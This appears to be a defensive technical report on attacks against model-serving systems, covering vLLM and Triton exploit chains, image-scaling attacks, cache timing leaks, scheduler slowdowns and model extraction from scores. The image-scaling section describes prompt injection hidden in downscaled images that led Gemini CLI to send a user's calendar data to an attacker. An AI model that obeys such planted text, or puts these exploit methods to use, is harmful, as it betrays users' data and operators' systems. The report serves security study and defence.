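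The video flaw arose because vLLM enforced its frame limit, 32 by default, only on videos that arrived as raw bytes. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-34755* (2026), the limit did not apply when a client sent the frames as a series of JPEG images encoded as text, so one request with thousands of frames could exhaust the server's memory. An unpacked full-HD frame takes about 6.2 megabytes, so 32 frames need about 200 megabytes and 5,000 need about 31 gigabytes. The safest place to enforce such a limit is a point that every input route must pass through.

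The placeholder flaw arose when a message's text did not match its attachments. When a user attaches a picture to a message, the server marks its position in the text with special tokens. A client could type the same characters without attaching anything. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3409* (2026), vLLM treated the typed characters as real markers, looked up the dimensions of the missing picture in an empty list, and failed. Pengyu Ding and Ziteng Xu of Ant Group, credited with the finding, reproduced the failure with a Qwen model. In some deployments the worker process exited, and capacity stayed lower until somebody restarted it manually.

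The server would have caught this by comparing the number of markers with the number of attachments. It should compare them after converting the text to tokens, since a search of the raw text might miss an unusual spelling that produces the same token. A more thorough remedy is to convert the client's text in a way that can never produce a control token. The model still receives the characters as ordinary text, so users lose very little.

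A single malformed request caused each of these crashes. An operator can look for more such requests by fuzzing, which is automated testing with deliberately odd inputs. Valid requests can also cause faults in combination, as the next section describes.

### What an error message can give away

The fifth flaw could give a stranger control of the server. According to NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, an invalid image made vLLM's imaging library raise an error, and vLLM sent the client the error text, which included an address in the server's memory. Operating systems place a program's data at random addresses so that an attacker who corrupts memory doesn't know where anything is. The leaked address reduced the guesses an attacker needed from 4 billion to about eight.

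An attacker who has a memory address still needs a way to corrupt memory, and vLLM's video decoder provided one. Its code for JPEG2000, an image format that can also be used for video frames, could write past the end of the memory set aside for a picture. GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026) describes how the two flaws together let a client run commands on the server by sending a link to a malicious video. A default installation of vLLM required no credentials, and setting an access key did not prevent the attack, because one route processed the request before checking the key. Servers that did not run a video model were unaffected.

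Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778* gives the vLLM flaw a severity score of 9.8 out of 10 and offers no workaround that meets the company's standards. According to OX Security's *Millions of AI Servers at Risk*, vLLM's developers removed addresses from error messages and switched to a repaired version of OpenCV, the video library. An operator who can't upgrade can stop serving video models. A strict list of accepted formats that left out JPEG2000, which few lenders would need, might also have helped if the operator could apply it to the frames inside a video as well as to the video file.

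A good rule for error messages is that they may repeat only what the client sent and what the public documentation contains. "Image 2 is smaller than the minimum of 32 by 32 pixels" follows this rule and lets an honest developer fix the problem. To apply the rule, the service keeps a short list of its own messages, matches each failure to one of them, and sends a general message with a reference number when nothing matches. It writes the original error text to a log. Access to the log needs limits too, since an internal address in that text is just as useful to an attacker who reads it there. With this approach, honest developers sometimes have to quote the reference number to support staff when a fuller message would have let them solve the problem themselves.

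This is safer than removing the dangerous parts of the library's message and passing on the rest, as a flaw in Triton, NVIDIA's serving program, shows. Triton runs Python models in a separate process and exchanges data with it through a region of shared memory whose name should stay private. *Breaking NVIDIA Triton*, by the cloud-security company Wiz, explains that a very large request could trigger an error message containing the region's full name. A filter that looked for memory addresses would have let the name through.

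Triton lets clients register their own shared memory regions to avoid sending large inputs over the network. It did not check whether the region a client named belonged to that client, so an attacker who knew the private region's name could register it, then read and change its contents through ordinary requests. The Wiz team considered this enough to take over the server, but withheld the details of the last step. NVIDIA fixed the flaws in version 25.07, released on August 4, 2025, less than three months after the team's report.

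INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23319* (2025), an entry from Spain's cybersecurity institute, assigns that number to a flaw that lets a request write outside its proper memory. The whole chain is best known by the same number, but the leaking message is CVE-2025-23320. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) NVIDIA Triton Inference Server SharedMemoryManager Error Message Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025) credits Ho Xuan Ninh and Tri Dang of Sea Security with reporting the same leak on June 3, 2025, 19 days after Wiz did. Since two teams found it so close together, others could have found it too.

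### How resizing can change a picture

Even when no error occurs, the model may receive a different input from the one the service checked. Amazon's hidden bins changed numeric fields, and a text value of "nan" can become a missing number. Images can change greatly, because many models accept only pictures of a fixed size and servers shrink larger ones to fit.

In the grid below, 9 stands for white and 0 for black.

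```
9 9 9 9 9 9
9 0 9 9 0 9
9 9 9 9 9 9
9 9 9 9 9 9
9 0 9 9 9 9
9 9 9 9 9 9
```

Suppose the server shrinks this to 2 by 2 pixels by keeping the middle pixel of each 3-by-3 block and discarding the other eight. This is a version of nearest-neighbour scaling, the simplest common method. The result is:

```
0 0
0 9
```

The original has 33 white pixels out of 36, but three of the four pixels that reach the model are black. If the server had averaged each block instead, the four values would have been 8, 8, 8 and 9, all white or nearly white.

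Real images are even easier to manipulate. Shrinking a picture from 1,024 by 1,024 pixels to 224 by 224 with nearest-neighbour scaling keeps fewer than 5% of the pixels. An attacker who controls those pixels controls what the model receives, while the rest can show a person something else. For each output pixel, bilinear scaling combines 4 neighbouring pixels and bicubic scaling combines 16, but both often ignore many other pixels and give some of those they use much more weight than others.

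Quiring, Müller and Rieck (2023), in *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning*, write the attack as an optimisation problem. Let S be the harmless picture, T the small picture that the attacker wants the model to see, and Δ the change to S:

minimise ‖Δ‖² subject to |scale(S + Δ) − T| ≤ ε at every pixel

The attacker looks for the smallest change that makes the shrunken picture match T to within a small tolerance ε, while keeping every pixel in the permitted range. This problem does not involve the model, so the attacker only needs to know the scaling method and the output size. Few combinations of the two are common, so test queries can reveal which one a service uses.

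*Seeing is Not Believing* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2019) introduced the image-scaling attack and automated it against several computer-vision applications. In one of its examples, reproduced in Bentham's Gaze's *Exploring an Attack on Image Scaling Algorithms* (2021), a picture of a flock of sheep becomes a picture of a wolf when it is scaled down. The classifier receives only the scaled-down picture, for which "wolf" is the correct label, so a better classifier would not help.

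The defence in Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), *Adversarial Preprocessing*, addresses the cause of the attack. One option is to use a scaling method that gives every pixel equal weight, such as the averaging in the example. An attacker who wants a black block then has to darken all nine of its pixels, which is easy to see. The other option is to keep the existing scaling method but first repair the pixels it will read, for example by replacing each with the median of its neighbours. In the grid, this turns all three black pixels white again. The defence also held in tests against attackers who knew about it and tried to get around it.

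### Hidden instructions in shrunken images

If shrinking a picture turns a sheep into a wolf, the model gives a wrong answer. With a language model, the shrunken picture can contain text that the model may follow as an instruction. This is a form of prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the model should only read.

*Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes tests using pictures with large dark areas that looked plain at full size. After bicubic scaling, the background turned red and black lettering stood out against it. In the main demonstration, a user gave such a picture to Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant, and the assistant used Zapier, a service that connects applications, to send the user's calendar data to the attacker's email address. Zapier's default setup allowed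 actions without asking the user. Trail of Bits also got the attack to work on Vertex AI Studio, Gemini's website and programming interface, Google Assistant on an Android phone, and Genspark, an AI agent product.

Before preparing the pictures, the team had to work out how each system resized images. It sent test patterns such as checkerboards and concentric circles, which each scaling method distorts in its own way. Users were unlikely to notice anything because Gemini CLI had no preview and Vertex AI Studio displayed the full-size picture instead of the resized one the model received.

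Trail of Bits showed that the attack worked on these products in August 2025 but gives no success rates. The products have since changed, so an auditor would have to repeat the tests on a current system. *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems* (Black Hat Europe, 2025), the summary of a conference talk, lists other processing steps that an attacker could use, including audio conversion and dithering (imitating colours with patterns of dots).

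### Does hidden preprocessing make a model harder to fool?

An adversarial example is an input with a small change that makes the model give a wrong answer. An attacker who sees only labels can find one by sending many slightly different pictures and seeing when the label changes. Preprocessing hinders this search because the attacker learns nothing from a change that the service discards before the model runs.

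In *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022) measured how much this protects a service. They put a single preprocessing step in front of an image classifier and ran standard attacks, first unmodified and then adapted to the step. The table shows how much one of these attacks, HopSkipJump, had to change a picture on average to get a wrong label. The change is measured as the straight-line distance between the two pictures' pixel values, each scaled from 0 to 1. A lower number means a less visible change and a stronger attack.

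| Step before the model | Attack ignores the step | Attack adapts to the step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | |
| Cropping, 256 to 224 pixels | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Nearest-neighbour scaling, 1,024 to 224 pixels | 16.5 | 3.7 |
| Bilinear scaling, 1,024 to 224 pixels | 25.5 | 6.0 |
| Reducing colours to 4 bits | 9.7 | 3.1 |
| JPEG compression, quality 60 | 9.2 | 1.5 |
| Compression by a neural network | 25.1 | 15.8 |

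Ignoring the preprocessing made attacks up to seven times less effective across the experiments. For nearest-neighbour scaling, the distance grew by a factor of 4.6, almost exactly the ratio of 1,024 to 224, as one would expect if the attack spread its changes evenly over the picture and the service discarded most of them. In the runs that Sitawarin and colleagues plotted, progress levelled off after about 10,000 queries, and the attack that ignored the preprocessing never caught up with the one that accounted for it.

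Most of the protection disappears when the attacker knows about the conversion step. JPEG compression made the model easier to attack, since the adapted attack needed a change of 1.5, compared with 3.6 on the model without compression. Neural-network compression kept the most protection, but the adapted attack still reduced the required change by more than a third.

Sitawarin and colleagues show how an attacker can discover the preprocessing step. The attacker first finds two pictures that differ by the smallest possible amount in a single pixel yet get different labels, which takes about 40 queries. Both pictures lie so close to the boundary between two classes that almost any further change will flip one of the labels. The attacker then guesses a preprocessing step and changes only what that step would discard. To test whether the service crops off a border, for example, the attacker alters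 only the border. If a label flips, some of the border must have reached the model, so the guess was wrong. If neither label changes over repeated trials, the guess is probably right.

They tested this on models hosted by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, where they could check their results against published settings. Identifying a crop took 52 queries on average, and identifying JPEG compression took 70. Identifying scaling took 632 when the attacker considered every size from 200 to 800 pixels, but only about 49 when the attacker tried just the common sizes and methods. The attacker needs to make these queries only once and can then use the knowledge for every later picture. Keeping the preprocessing undocumented therefore adds at most a few hundred queries to the attacker's total in typical cases.

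### What the remedies cost

Limits on counts are the fastest protection to apply, since comparing two numbers takes almost no time, but they can give honest users with large inputs worse results. With a limit of 32 frames, a model receives one frame for nearly every two minutes of an hour-long video, and those frames may not show what the user is asking about. The operator can set a higher limit for customers who need it, provided the server has enough memory to process several of their inputs at once.

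An isolated decoder runs in a separate process with a memory limit, a time limit and no access to the network or the model. A malicious file may still crash or take over the decoder, but the attacker then controls a process that contains very little. Isolation requires extra engineering and adds some delay, because the decoded pictures have to travel from one process to the other. The channel between the processes also needs protection, since Triton already ran its Python models in a separate process and the attack that Wiz described went through the shared memory between that process and the server. For a service that accepts video from strangers, the extra work and delay are still easy to justify, given what the JPEG2000 flaw made possible.

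Robust scaling prevents the image-scaling attack without requiring users to do anything. It is slower, because averaging reads all 1,048,576 pixels of a 1,024-by-1,024 picture, while nearest-neighbour scaling reads 50,176. The extra time is probably minor compared with running a large model, but it may matter in a real-time system with a small one. Predictions can also shift slightly if the new scaling method differs from the one used on the training pictures, so the operator should measure accuracy again before switching. Trail of Bits prefers to avoid downscaling by limiting the dimensions of uploads. This is simpler, but users would have to shrink an ordinary phone photograph before uploading it.

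Validation after conversion means running content checks on the data the model will receive. A filter that looks for forbidden pictures or hidden instructions, for example, should examine the shrunken image. This adds little work if it replaces an earlier check on the full-size image. If the operator wants both checks, each picture needs two passes, and the service has already done the work of decoding any picture it rejects after conversion.

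The operator can also compare the two versions to detect attempted attacks, which robust scaling can't reveal. One method shrinks the picture, enlarges it again and measures how much it differs from the original. In the 2023 experiments by Quiring and colleagues, this method classified 98.5% of pictures correctly when the attack replaced the whole image. Another method, which looks for the regular spacing of the altered pixels, classified every picture correctly. When the attack changed only a small area, the best method fell to about 90%, and comparing the whole shrunken and enlarged picture with the original did no better than guessing. The methods based on spacing also failed against attackers who adapted to them, so Quiring and colleagues recommend combining both kinds. The method with the perfect score raised no false alarms, but each test included only about 290 ordinary pictures, so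 the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 1%. At that rate, a service that receives a million ordinary pictures a day would raise about 10,000 false alarms daily.

Showing users the converted picture helps when the user is the victim, as in the calendar demonstration. The preview takes up some screen space, works only if people look at it, and doesn't protect automated systems that process pictures with no one present. If the user is the attacker, for instance someone trying to get a forbidden picture past a filter, the preview reveals how the service resizes images. This matters little, because the attacker could find that out with a few dozen queries anyway.

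For assistants that can act on a user's behalf, Trail of Bits considers the strongest defence to be a rule outside the image pipeline: text in an input should never trigger a sensitive action unless the user confirms it. This works however the text got there, including through conversion steps that nobody has examined yet. But each confirmation request interrupts the user, and people who see many of them may start approving them without reading, so it makes sense to reserve them for actions that send data out or can't be undone.

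## Running many clients' requests on shared hardware

Unlike the crashes in the previous section, some faults require two or more requests, all of them valid. Language-model servers are especially exposed to these faults because a model may spend a minute on one reply, while its intermediate results take up gigabytes of memory that other clients' requests also need. A small loan model, by comparison, answers in milliseconds and keeps nothing afterwards.

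### Batches and the KV cache

A graphics processor (GPU) has to read most or all of a model's weights from memory to produce one token. It can apply the same weights to many requests at once, so servers process requests in batches. With static batching, the older method, the server starts a new batch only when the last reply in the current one is finished, so a client who wants 20 words may wait for one who wants 2,000. The open-source systems vLLM and SGLang use continuous batching, in which the scheduler removes finished requests and admits waiting ones after every token.

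The intermediate results are called keys and values. In each layer, the model computes a key and a value for every token, and later tokens use them to draw on the earlier text. The server stores them in the KV cache so that it doesn't have to process the whole conversation again for every new token. The formula for the size of this cache appears in the work of Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service*:

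bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

For a model with 36 layers, 8 heads, 128 numbers per head and 2 bytes per number, the key-value cache takes 147,456 bytes per token, so a conversation of 10,000 tokens needs about 1.5 gigabytes. When memory runs out, the scheduler can make new requests wait or pause a running request (preemption). If it pauses a request, it either copies that request's cache to the computer's main memory or deletes the cache and recomputes it later.

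A token's keys and values depend only on that token and the ones before it. If two prompts begin with the same 3,000 tokens, the server can compute their keys and values once and use them for both prompts, which is called prefix caching. A lender's chat assistant benefits a lot, since every conversation starts with the same instructions. The server must compute everything from the first token that differs onward separately for each prompt.

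A request's effect on the server therefore depends on the other requests in the batch and the contents of the cache at that moment. A validator that examines one request on arrival doesn't have this information. Concurrency can also make the validator itself fail. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-73557* (2026) describes a check in vLLM that relied on a setting shared by the whole process. Inputs processed at the same time could interfere with that setting and let an invalid embedding through.

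### Valid requests that cause faults together

*Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes GRIEF, a fuzzer that searches for such faults by sending timed sequences of valid requests. GRIEF varies when requests start, overlap and stop, and which of them share a prefix. The researchers tested vLLM and SGLang for eight hours each on their own servers, using a Qwen model with only half a billion parameters so that the tests would run quickly.

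The paper gives the total as 15 potential vulnerabilities, of which developers confirmed 10 and two received CVE numbers. Its breakdown by class adds up to only 13:

| Class of fault | vLLM | SGLang | Total | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted state or failed isolation | 5 | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| Severe slowdown | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Crash or hang | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The confirmed faults add up to 10, so the two missing ones must be unconfirmed. The paper does not explain the difference, and 10 is the safer number to cite.

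In the example of corrupted state, one client's request changed the answer another client received. Zhao and colleagues gave a larger Qwen model school arithmetic problems with known answers. They ran each problem alone, alongside an ordinary request, and alongside a request designed to trigger the fault. One problem was to find how many baby outfits a woman has after gifts of 24, 48 and 15. Over ten trials each, the model always gave the correct answer, 87, when the problem ran alone, and always answered 63 when it ran with the trigger. The wrong answer was fluent and neatly formatted, and the server reported no error.

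The cause is disputed. According to the original report, VulDB's *vllm-project vLLM 0.19.0 Use of Uninitialized Resource*, vLLM reused blocks of cache memory without clearing them, so it could compute one client's answer using data left over from another client's request, which would be a serious privacy problem. But OSV's *CVE-2026-7141* (2026) marks the vulnerability as disputed and notes that the proposed patch did not fix it. It quotes a third party who thinks rounding could explain the changed answers. Batches of different shapes can use different GPU routines, which add numbers in a different order and round differently. If two candidates for the next token are almost tied, a tiny rounding difference can change which one is chosen, and that choice affects the rest of the answer.

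The evidence is mixed on whether rounding or leaked data caused the wrong answers. GRIEF discards cases where the two tokens were nearly tied, and an ordinary second request left the answers unchanged. Both findings count against rounding. But when the team replaced the trigger's text with two unrelated texts, the wrong answers stayed exactly the same. This is hard to reconcile with leaked text, though leftover data of some other kind could still be responsible. The wrong total of 63 is also the sum of 48 and 15, both from the victim's own problem. GCVE (2026), another vulnerability database, mentions an optional vLLM mode that keeps results the same whatever the batch. If an auditor turns on that mode and the wrong answers persist, rounding is probably not the cause.

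The slowdown is better established. When eight clients sent ordinary requests to Zhao and colleagues' vLLM server, the median wait for a first token was 12.1 milliseconds. A ninth client then kept sending a particular valid request, never more than one at a time. Over the next 47 minutes, only 16 of the other clients' requests received a first token, with a median wait of 18.8 seconds. After the attack stopped, the median returned to 12.2 milliseconds. The paper reports a 1,361-fold increase during the attack, although the medians before and during it give about 1,550. Both figures understate the damage because they exclude requests that never got an answer.

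The bottleneck was the CPU, where the attacker's request created extra work in the one loop that drives every client's request. The operating system kept interrupting this loop, and the GPU sat idle in between. OSV's *CVE-2026-9540* appears to describe the same flaw in vLLM 0.19.0, with a fix awaiting acceptance.

The crash affected SGLang when it served several LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that customise a shared model for different customers. When several pressures combined, including a nearly full cache and a burst of requests for different adapters, the scheduler's record of the active adapters no longer matched the ones in memory, and the server shut down. The server handled each pressure correctly when it occurred alone. GRIEF found the crash in about two minutes, and replaying the sequence crashed a fresh server in about ten seconds. The server often completed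 other requests between the trigger and the crash, so its logs looked normal until it shut down. OSV's *CVE-2026-10300* (2026), which matches this crash in version and component, rates it as low severity and difficult to exploit. The replay worked reliably, so operators who rent out adapters should probably take the crash more seriously than this rating suggests.

### Delaying the scheduler instead of the model

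Older delay attacks try to increase the computation that a single inference needs. Some use sponge examples, which are inputs designed to maximise a model's computing time and energy use. Others make a language model write for as long as possible, and researchers have reported replies that took 7 to 10 times as long as normal. These attacks delay the attacker's own reply, but other clients may hardly notice.

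Wang and colleagues measured this on a vLLM server with one 48-gigabyte GPU and batches of 16 requests. Even when between half and three quarters of the requests came from a strong attack of this kind, the other users waited only about 3% to 5.7% longer for their first token. Later tokens took about 7% longer. Continuous batching explains the result. A request that never ends occupies one of the 16 places, and the other 15 keep turning over. As long as the server is stable and has memory to spare, the average extra wait for a first token is at most

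(time to process the attacker's prompt) / (batch size)

If the attacker's prompt takes 0.8 seconds to process, that is 0.05 seconds, no matter how long the reply gets.

The team's own attack exploits the fact that the limit no longer holds when the cache memory is full. The attack first fills the memory with requests that produce long replies. If, for example, 30 blocks are free and the first request in the queue needs 40, a scheduler that serves requests strictly in order of arrival makes a request that needs only 5 wait behind it. The attack then keeps memory use right at capacity, where a little extra text forces the scheduler to pause someone else's request and restore it later, so ten more tokens from the attacker can make the server recompute a 10,000-token conversation.

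An outside client can estimate the server's memory use, which it can't read directly, from the speed of its own replies. For every new token, the GPU has to read the caches of all the requests in the batch, so tokens arrive more slowly as memory fills up. An attacker can use this estimate to spend money only when it will have an effect.

The attack increased the wait for a first token by as much as 75 to 742 times compared with normal traffic, depending on the setup. It also cost 30% to 40% less than earlier attacks. These results come from vLLM. Each server has its own cache memory, so an attacker would have to fill the caches of many servers to slow down a large provider. A lender that runs its assistant on one or two machines is much easier to slow down.

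The mechanism suggests several countermeasures. The operator can cap the share of cache memory that any one client may hold, which makes the cache harder to fill. The scheduler can let small requests go ahead of a large one that doesn't fit, with a time limit so that the large one eventually runs. It can also stop admitting requests a little before memory is full, which leaves room for running replies to grow and avoids most preemption, but wastes some memory under normal load. Wang and colleagues argue that standard scheduling rules cannot easily cope with the attack because their designers planned for occasional congestion, not for a client who deliberately holds the server at its limit.

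### What a fast reply reveals

If clients share a prefix cache, the speed of a reply can reveal whether someone else recently sent the same text. Suppose a lender's employee has asked the company's AI assistant to summarise a long complaint from a named customer. An attacker with access to the same assistant sends a guess at that request, including the text of the complaint, and measures how long the first token takes to arrive.

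Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama (2026), in *The Illusion of Local Privacy*, measured the difference with a Qwen model on llama.cpp, a program that many people use to run models on their own computers:

| | Prefix already in the cache | Prefix new to the server |
|---|---|---|
| Time to first token on the same machine | 47 ms | 1,150 ms |
| With an average network round trip of 78 ms added | about 125 ms | about 1,228 ms |

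An attacker who gets a reply after 130 milliseconds can tell that the guess was right. With 50 cached and 50 new prefixes for each of four models, the response times of the two groups did not overlap, even over a real internet connection. In simulations, network delays had to vary by considerably more than 100 milliseconds before they began to hide the difference.

Guessing a whole complaint is hard, but an attacker who has part of a text can try to extend it one token at a time. This is harder to do reliably than the attack in the example, because one extra token saves the server very little work and so makes only a small difference in time. Each guess also puts the guessed text into the cache, so an attacker who repeats a guess may only be measuring the effect of their first attempt. The leak works best for confirming a suspicion about a long, predictable text, such as a form letter with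 one name filled in.

*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025), by Gu and colleagues, tested commercial services for this problem. A cache can serve one user, one organisation or everyone, and only a cache shared by everyone exposes a client to strangers. In September and October 2024, the team found prompt caching at 8 of 17 providers, 7 of which shared a cache among all users. At least five companies made changes after the team told them.

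More than a year later, in *CacheProbe*, Fahey (2026) tested one model at each of three providers: OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks. One account sent a random prompt of 4,096 tokens, and another sent a prompt with the same first 3,891 tokens. Fahey found no sharing between the accounts when they used the providers directly, but did find it when both went through OpenRouter, a company that passes its customers' requests on to many providers. By default, OpenRouter used its own credentials, so each provider treated all of OpenRouter's customers as one organisation.

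The evidence for Fireworks was the timing. For Groq the timing was inconclusive, but the cached-token counts in the replies showed that the second account was getting cached results every time. For OpenAI the second account got cached results in only 4.8% of requests. Customers who gave OpenRouter their own provider credentials were isolated again. OpenRouter acknowledged Fahey's report in late 2025 and asked to see the code, but Fahey heard nothing further.

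A lender whose website sends every applicant's questions through one account is in the same position as OpenRouter. The provider separates the lender's cache from other companies' caches, but all the applicants share it. OpenAI lets developers attach a key that influences which server handles a request, but Fahey points out that this only makes sharing less likely, since requests with different keys can reach the same server.

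Clients can also access each other's data without measuring anything. llama.cpp has an optional feature that saves a conversation's cache to disk and restores it later. It required a valid access key but did not check whether the key's holder owned the conversation. In all 200 of Ibrahim and colleagues' trials, one client could restore another's conversation, and in 126 of them the model then repeated a secret from it. Recording an owner for each saved conversation and checking it on every request fixes this and adds almost no overhead.

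### What it costs to keep clients apart

Separate caches for each client stop the timing leak, but the server then has to process shared text again for every client. Providers' discounts for cached text give a rough idea of how much this extra processing costs. According to Fahey, OpenAI charged 90% less for cached input tokens on its GPT-5 models. Suppose a lender's assistant has 3,000 tokens of instructions, and 1,000 applicants send it five messages each before the cache entries expire. With one cache for everybody, the lender pays for the instructions once in full and 4,999 times at a tenth of the price, the equivalent of about 1.5 million full-price tokens. With a cache for each applicant, it pays in full 1,000 times and at the discount 4,000 times, the equivalent of 4.2 million. If each applicant sends only one message, separate caches make the instructions almost ten times as expensive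 and don't speed up anyone's first reply.

The lender can avoid most of this by sharing only the cache for the instructions, which contain no personal data, and keeping everything after them separate. A stranger could still confirm a guess about the instructions, but that matters only if the instructions are secret.

Researchers are looking for forms of isolation that reduce performance less. Some designs isolate only the prefixes that a classifier marks as sensitive, but *Mirage* (2026) points out that harmless users of a marked prefix then lose the benefit of sharing. *Mirage* keeps all prefixes in a shared cache and disguises the timing once requests for a prefix begin to look like probing. This preserves more speed, but the protection depends on recognising the probes early enough. *Isonomy* (2026) aims to isolate every request at nearly the throughput of full sharing. Disguising timing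 alone does not prevent leaks through the count of cached tokens in the reply. Removing the count closes that leak but makes it harder for honest developers to check their bills.

Clearing the KV cache after each request is a separate precaution, which guards against data left in memory. Ibrahim and colleagues found that it changed the average response time by less than 0.6%. After also clearing some other parts of memory, they could still recover prompts from 11 of 12 earlier users, because the server had made further copies of the text. A client on the network would need to exploit another flaw to read those copies.

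Quotas based on resource use address the delay attacks. A limit on simultaneous requests would not have stopped the slowdown that GRIEF found, since the attacker never had more than one running. For the KV cache, the quota should measure memory multiplied by time. A request that holds an average of 10,000 tokens for a minute uses 600,000 token-seconds, and one that holds 500 tokens for five seconds uses 2,500, but a quota on requests counts them the same. The operator should also measure processor time, which was the scarce resource in GRIEF's case. Honest clients who summarise long contracts will reach such a quota sooner and find it harder to predict than a simple count. The server also doesn't know in advance how long a reply will be. It can reserve enough quota for the longest permitted reply and return the rest, but a client near the limit may then have to wait unnecessarily.

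Limits on parameters are quicker to apply. NVD's *CVE-2026-34756* describes a vLLM parameter that had no upper limit before version 0.19.0, so one request could exhaust the server's memory. A maximum value fixes this. But permitted settings caused the slowdown in version 0.19.0 itself, so the operator has to limit combinations of settings too, for instance by estimating the total work a request's settings imply and rejecting the request if the estimate exceeds a ceiling. The check takes almost no time, but it will turn away a few developers who have a real use for an extreme combination, and it covers only the combinations that somebody has thought to test.

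Fair scheduling gives each client a turn, or a share of the memory, instead of serving requests in order of arrival. When the server is quiet, this wastes very little capacity, because one client can borrow what the others aren't using. Taking borrowed memory back means pausing a request and later restoring it, so a scheduler that lends too much can cause the same preemption that the attack does. An attacker with ten accounts gets ten shares unless the operator can link the accounts. No scheduling rule helps if the scheduler itself is not running, as happened when the operating system kept interrupting vLLM's main loop.

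The most dependable protection is to give a client its own server, which keeps other clients away from its cache, batches and scheduler, including any parts with undiscovered flaws. The client pays for the GPU around the clock, even when no applicants are online. That may be reasonable for a bank with confidential files and steady traffic, but it is far too expensive for a small lender with a few dozen questions a day.

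## How much of the score to return

After the model runs, the operator decides how much of the result to return to the client. A lender's model might give an applicant a default probability of 0.9241418199787566. The lender can return all sixteen digits, as Amazon did in 2016, or round the score to 0.92. If the model has more than two classes, such as "repays", "pays late" and "defaults", the lender can return scores for only the one or two most likely. The most restrictive option is to return only the label.

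### Solving for the weights

For a logistic regression, the logit turns every returned score into a linear equation. A model with d inputs has d weights and a constant, so d + 1 suitable queries determine everything. The two-input model from the section on incomplete queries has weights of 2 and −1 and a constant of 0.5. Even if the service rejects blanks and zeros, an attacker can recover these numbers from three complete records:

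| First input | Second input | Score | Logit | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | .8176 | 1.5 | w₁ + w₂ + b = 1.5 |
| 2 | 1 | .9707 | 3.5 | 2w₁ + w₂ + b = 3.5 |
| 1 | 3 | .3775 | −0.5 | w₁ + 3w₂ + b = −0.5 |

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives w₁ = 2. Subtracting it from the third gives 2w₂ = −2, so w₂ = −1, and then b must be 0.5.

The records have to be independent, meaning that no equation follows from the others. From the inputs (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), the attacker would learn that the weights add up to 1 and that the constant is 0.5, but not how the 1 divides between the two weights. Random records are almost always independent, so the attacker can choose all the queries in advance and send them as one batch, without the step-by-step search that copying a tree requires.

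Tramèr and colleagues copied six binary models this way, using 41 queries on average and 113 for the largest model. The copies gave the same labels as the originals on every input tested, with probabilities that differed by less than a billionth. Copying the largest model would have cost under ten cents at Google's minimum price in 2016. The size of the training set makes no difference to the attacker.

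A softmax model extends logistic regression to several classes. It has a separate set of weights for each class and scales the results so that the probabilities add up to 1. Tramèr and colleagues found the unknowns numerically, using about one query for each. On Amazon's service they copied a model that recognises handwritten digits from 64 pixel values. This took 650 queries, 70 seconds and seven cents, and the copy matched the original on every input tested. In principle, 65 queries with full-precision replies could have been enough. The logarithm of the ratio between two class scores is linear in the inputs, so those replies determine all the differences between the classes' weights, which are all the predictions depend on.

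Neural networks take more queries to copy, and there is no formula for how many. Tramèr and colleagues attacked a small network with 2,225 unknown parameters on their own computer. A copy made with 1,112 queries agreed with the original on 98.17% of test records, and one made with 11,125 queries agreed on 99.96%. More queries help because the fitting procedure can produce weights that reproduce the collected replies but give different outputs from the original on other inputs.

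Precise scores can also expose training records if the model stores some of them. Kernel logistic regression, for example, classifies an input by comparing it with stored training examples. Tramèr and colleagues built such a model that stored 20 images of handwritten digits. They solved for the pixels of those images along with the model's parameters, and recovered recognisable versions of the images. None of the services offered this kind of model at the time, but an operator who hosts a custom model should find out whether it stores training examples before returning precise scores.

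### What rounding does

Rounding the score adds an error to each of the attacker's equations. The error is usually larger for scores near 0 and 1, where the logistic curve is nearly flat and a small change in the score corresponds to a large change in the weighted sum. Rounding .924 to .92 moves the logit from 2.50 to 2.44, while rounding .994 to .99 moves it from 5.11 to 4.60, about nine times as far. A score that rounds to 1.00 gives no usable equation.

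An attacker can get around much of the protection that rounding provides. Near a score of .5, rounding to two decimals shifts the logit by at most about .02, so choosing inputs that score near .5 helps. Sending more queries than there are unknowns lets some of the errors cancel out. The attacker can also vary one input until the reply changes from .92 to .93. The true score there is almost exactly .925, which again gives the attacker a precise equation. Finding this point takes about a dozen queries.

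Tramèr and colleagues tested their ordinary attack on softmax models that returned rounded scores. Rounding to five decimals, as BigML already did, or to four made no difference. Rounding to three or two made the copies less accurate, but they were still far better than copies made from labels alone.

With decision trees, the attacker uses the score as a tag to recognise a leaf, and rounding gives more leaves the same tag. The effect varied widely among the trees from BigML's gallery. Rounding the confidence scores did not affect the attacks on the two trees that predict a number, because each leaf predicted a different number. The attacks on the IRS and Email Importance trees weakened only when the scores were rounded to two decimals. For the other classification trees, rounding to three or four decimals seriously weakened the attack. An operator can find out which group a tree belongs to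 by rounding its scores offline and counting the distinct tags that remain.

Rounding scores is a reasonable defence for some decision trees but a weak one for logistic models. Most honest clients lose so little from rounding that a service rarely has a good reason to return more than three or four decimals, even though the benefit may be small.

### Copying a model from labels

For a two-class model, a label is the score rounded to a whole number. It changes only where the score crosses 0.5, and the attacker can search for that crossing. In the example model, the label changes when the first input reaches −0.25 if the second is held at 0, and when it reaches 0.25 if the second is held at 1. These two points determine the boundary line between "high risk" and "low risk". If the first input ranges from −1 to 1, locating each point to three decimals takes about 11 queries, so the attacker needs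 about 22 queries instead of three.

The attacker's copy can reproduce every label without showing how confident the original model is, because doubling both weights and the constant changes the confidence but doesn't move the boundary. Someone who wants free loan decisions may not care, but a rival who wants to set interest rates by risk would.

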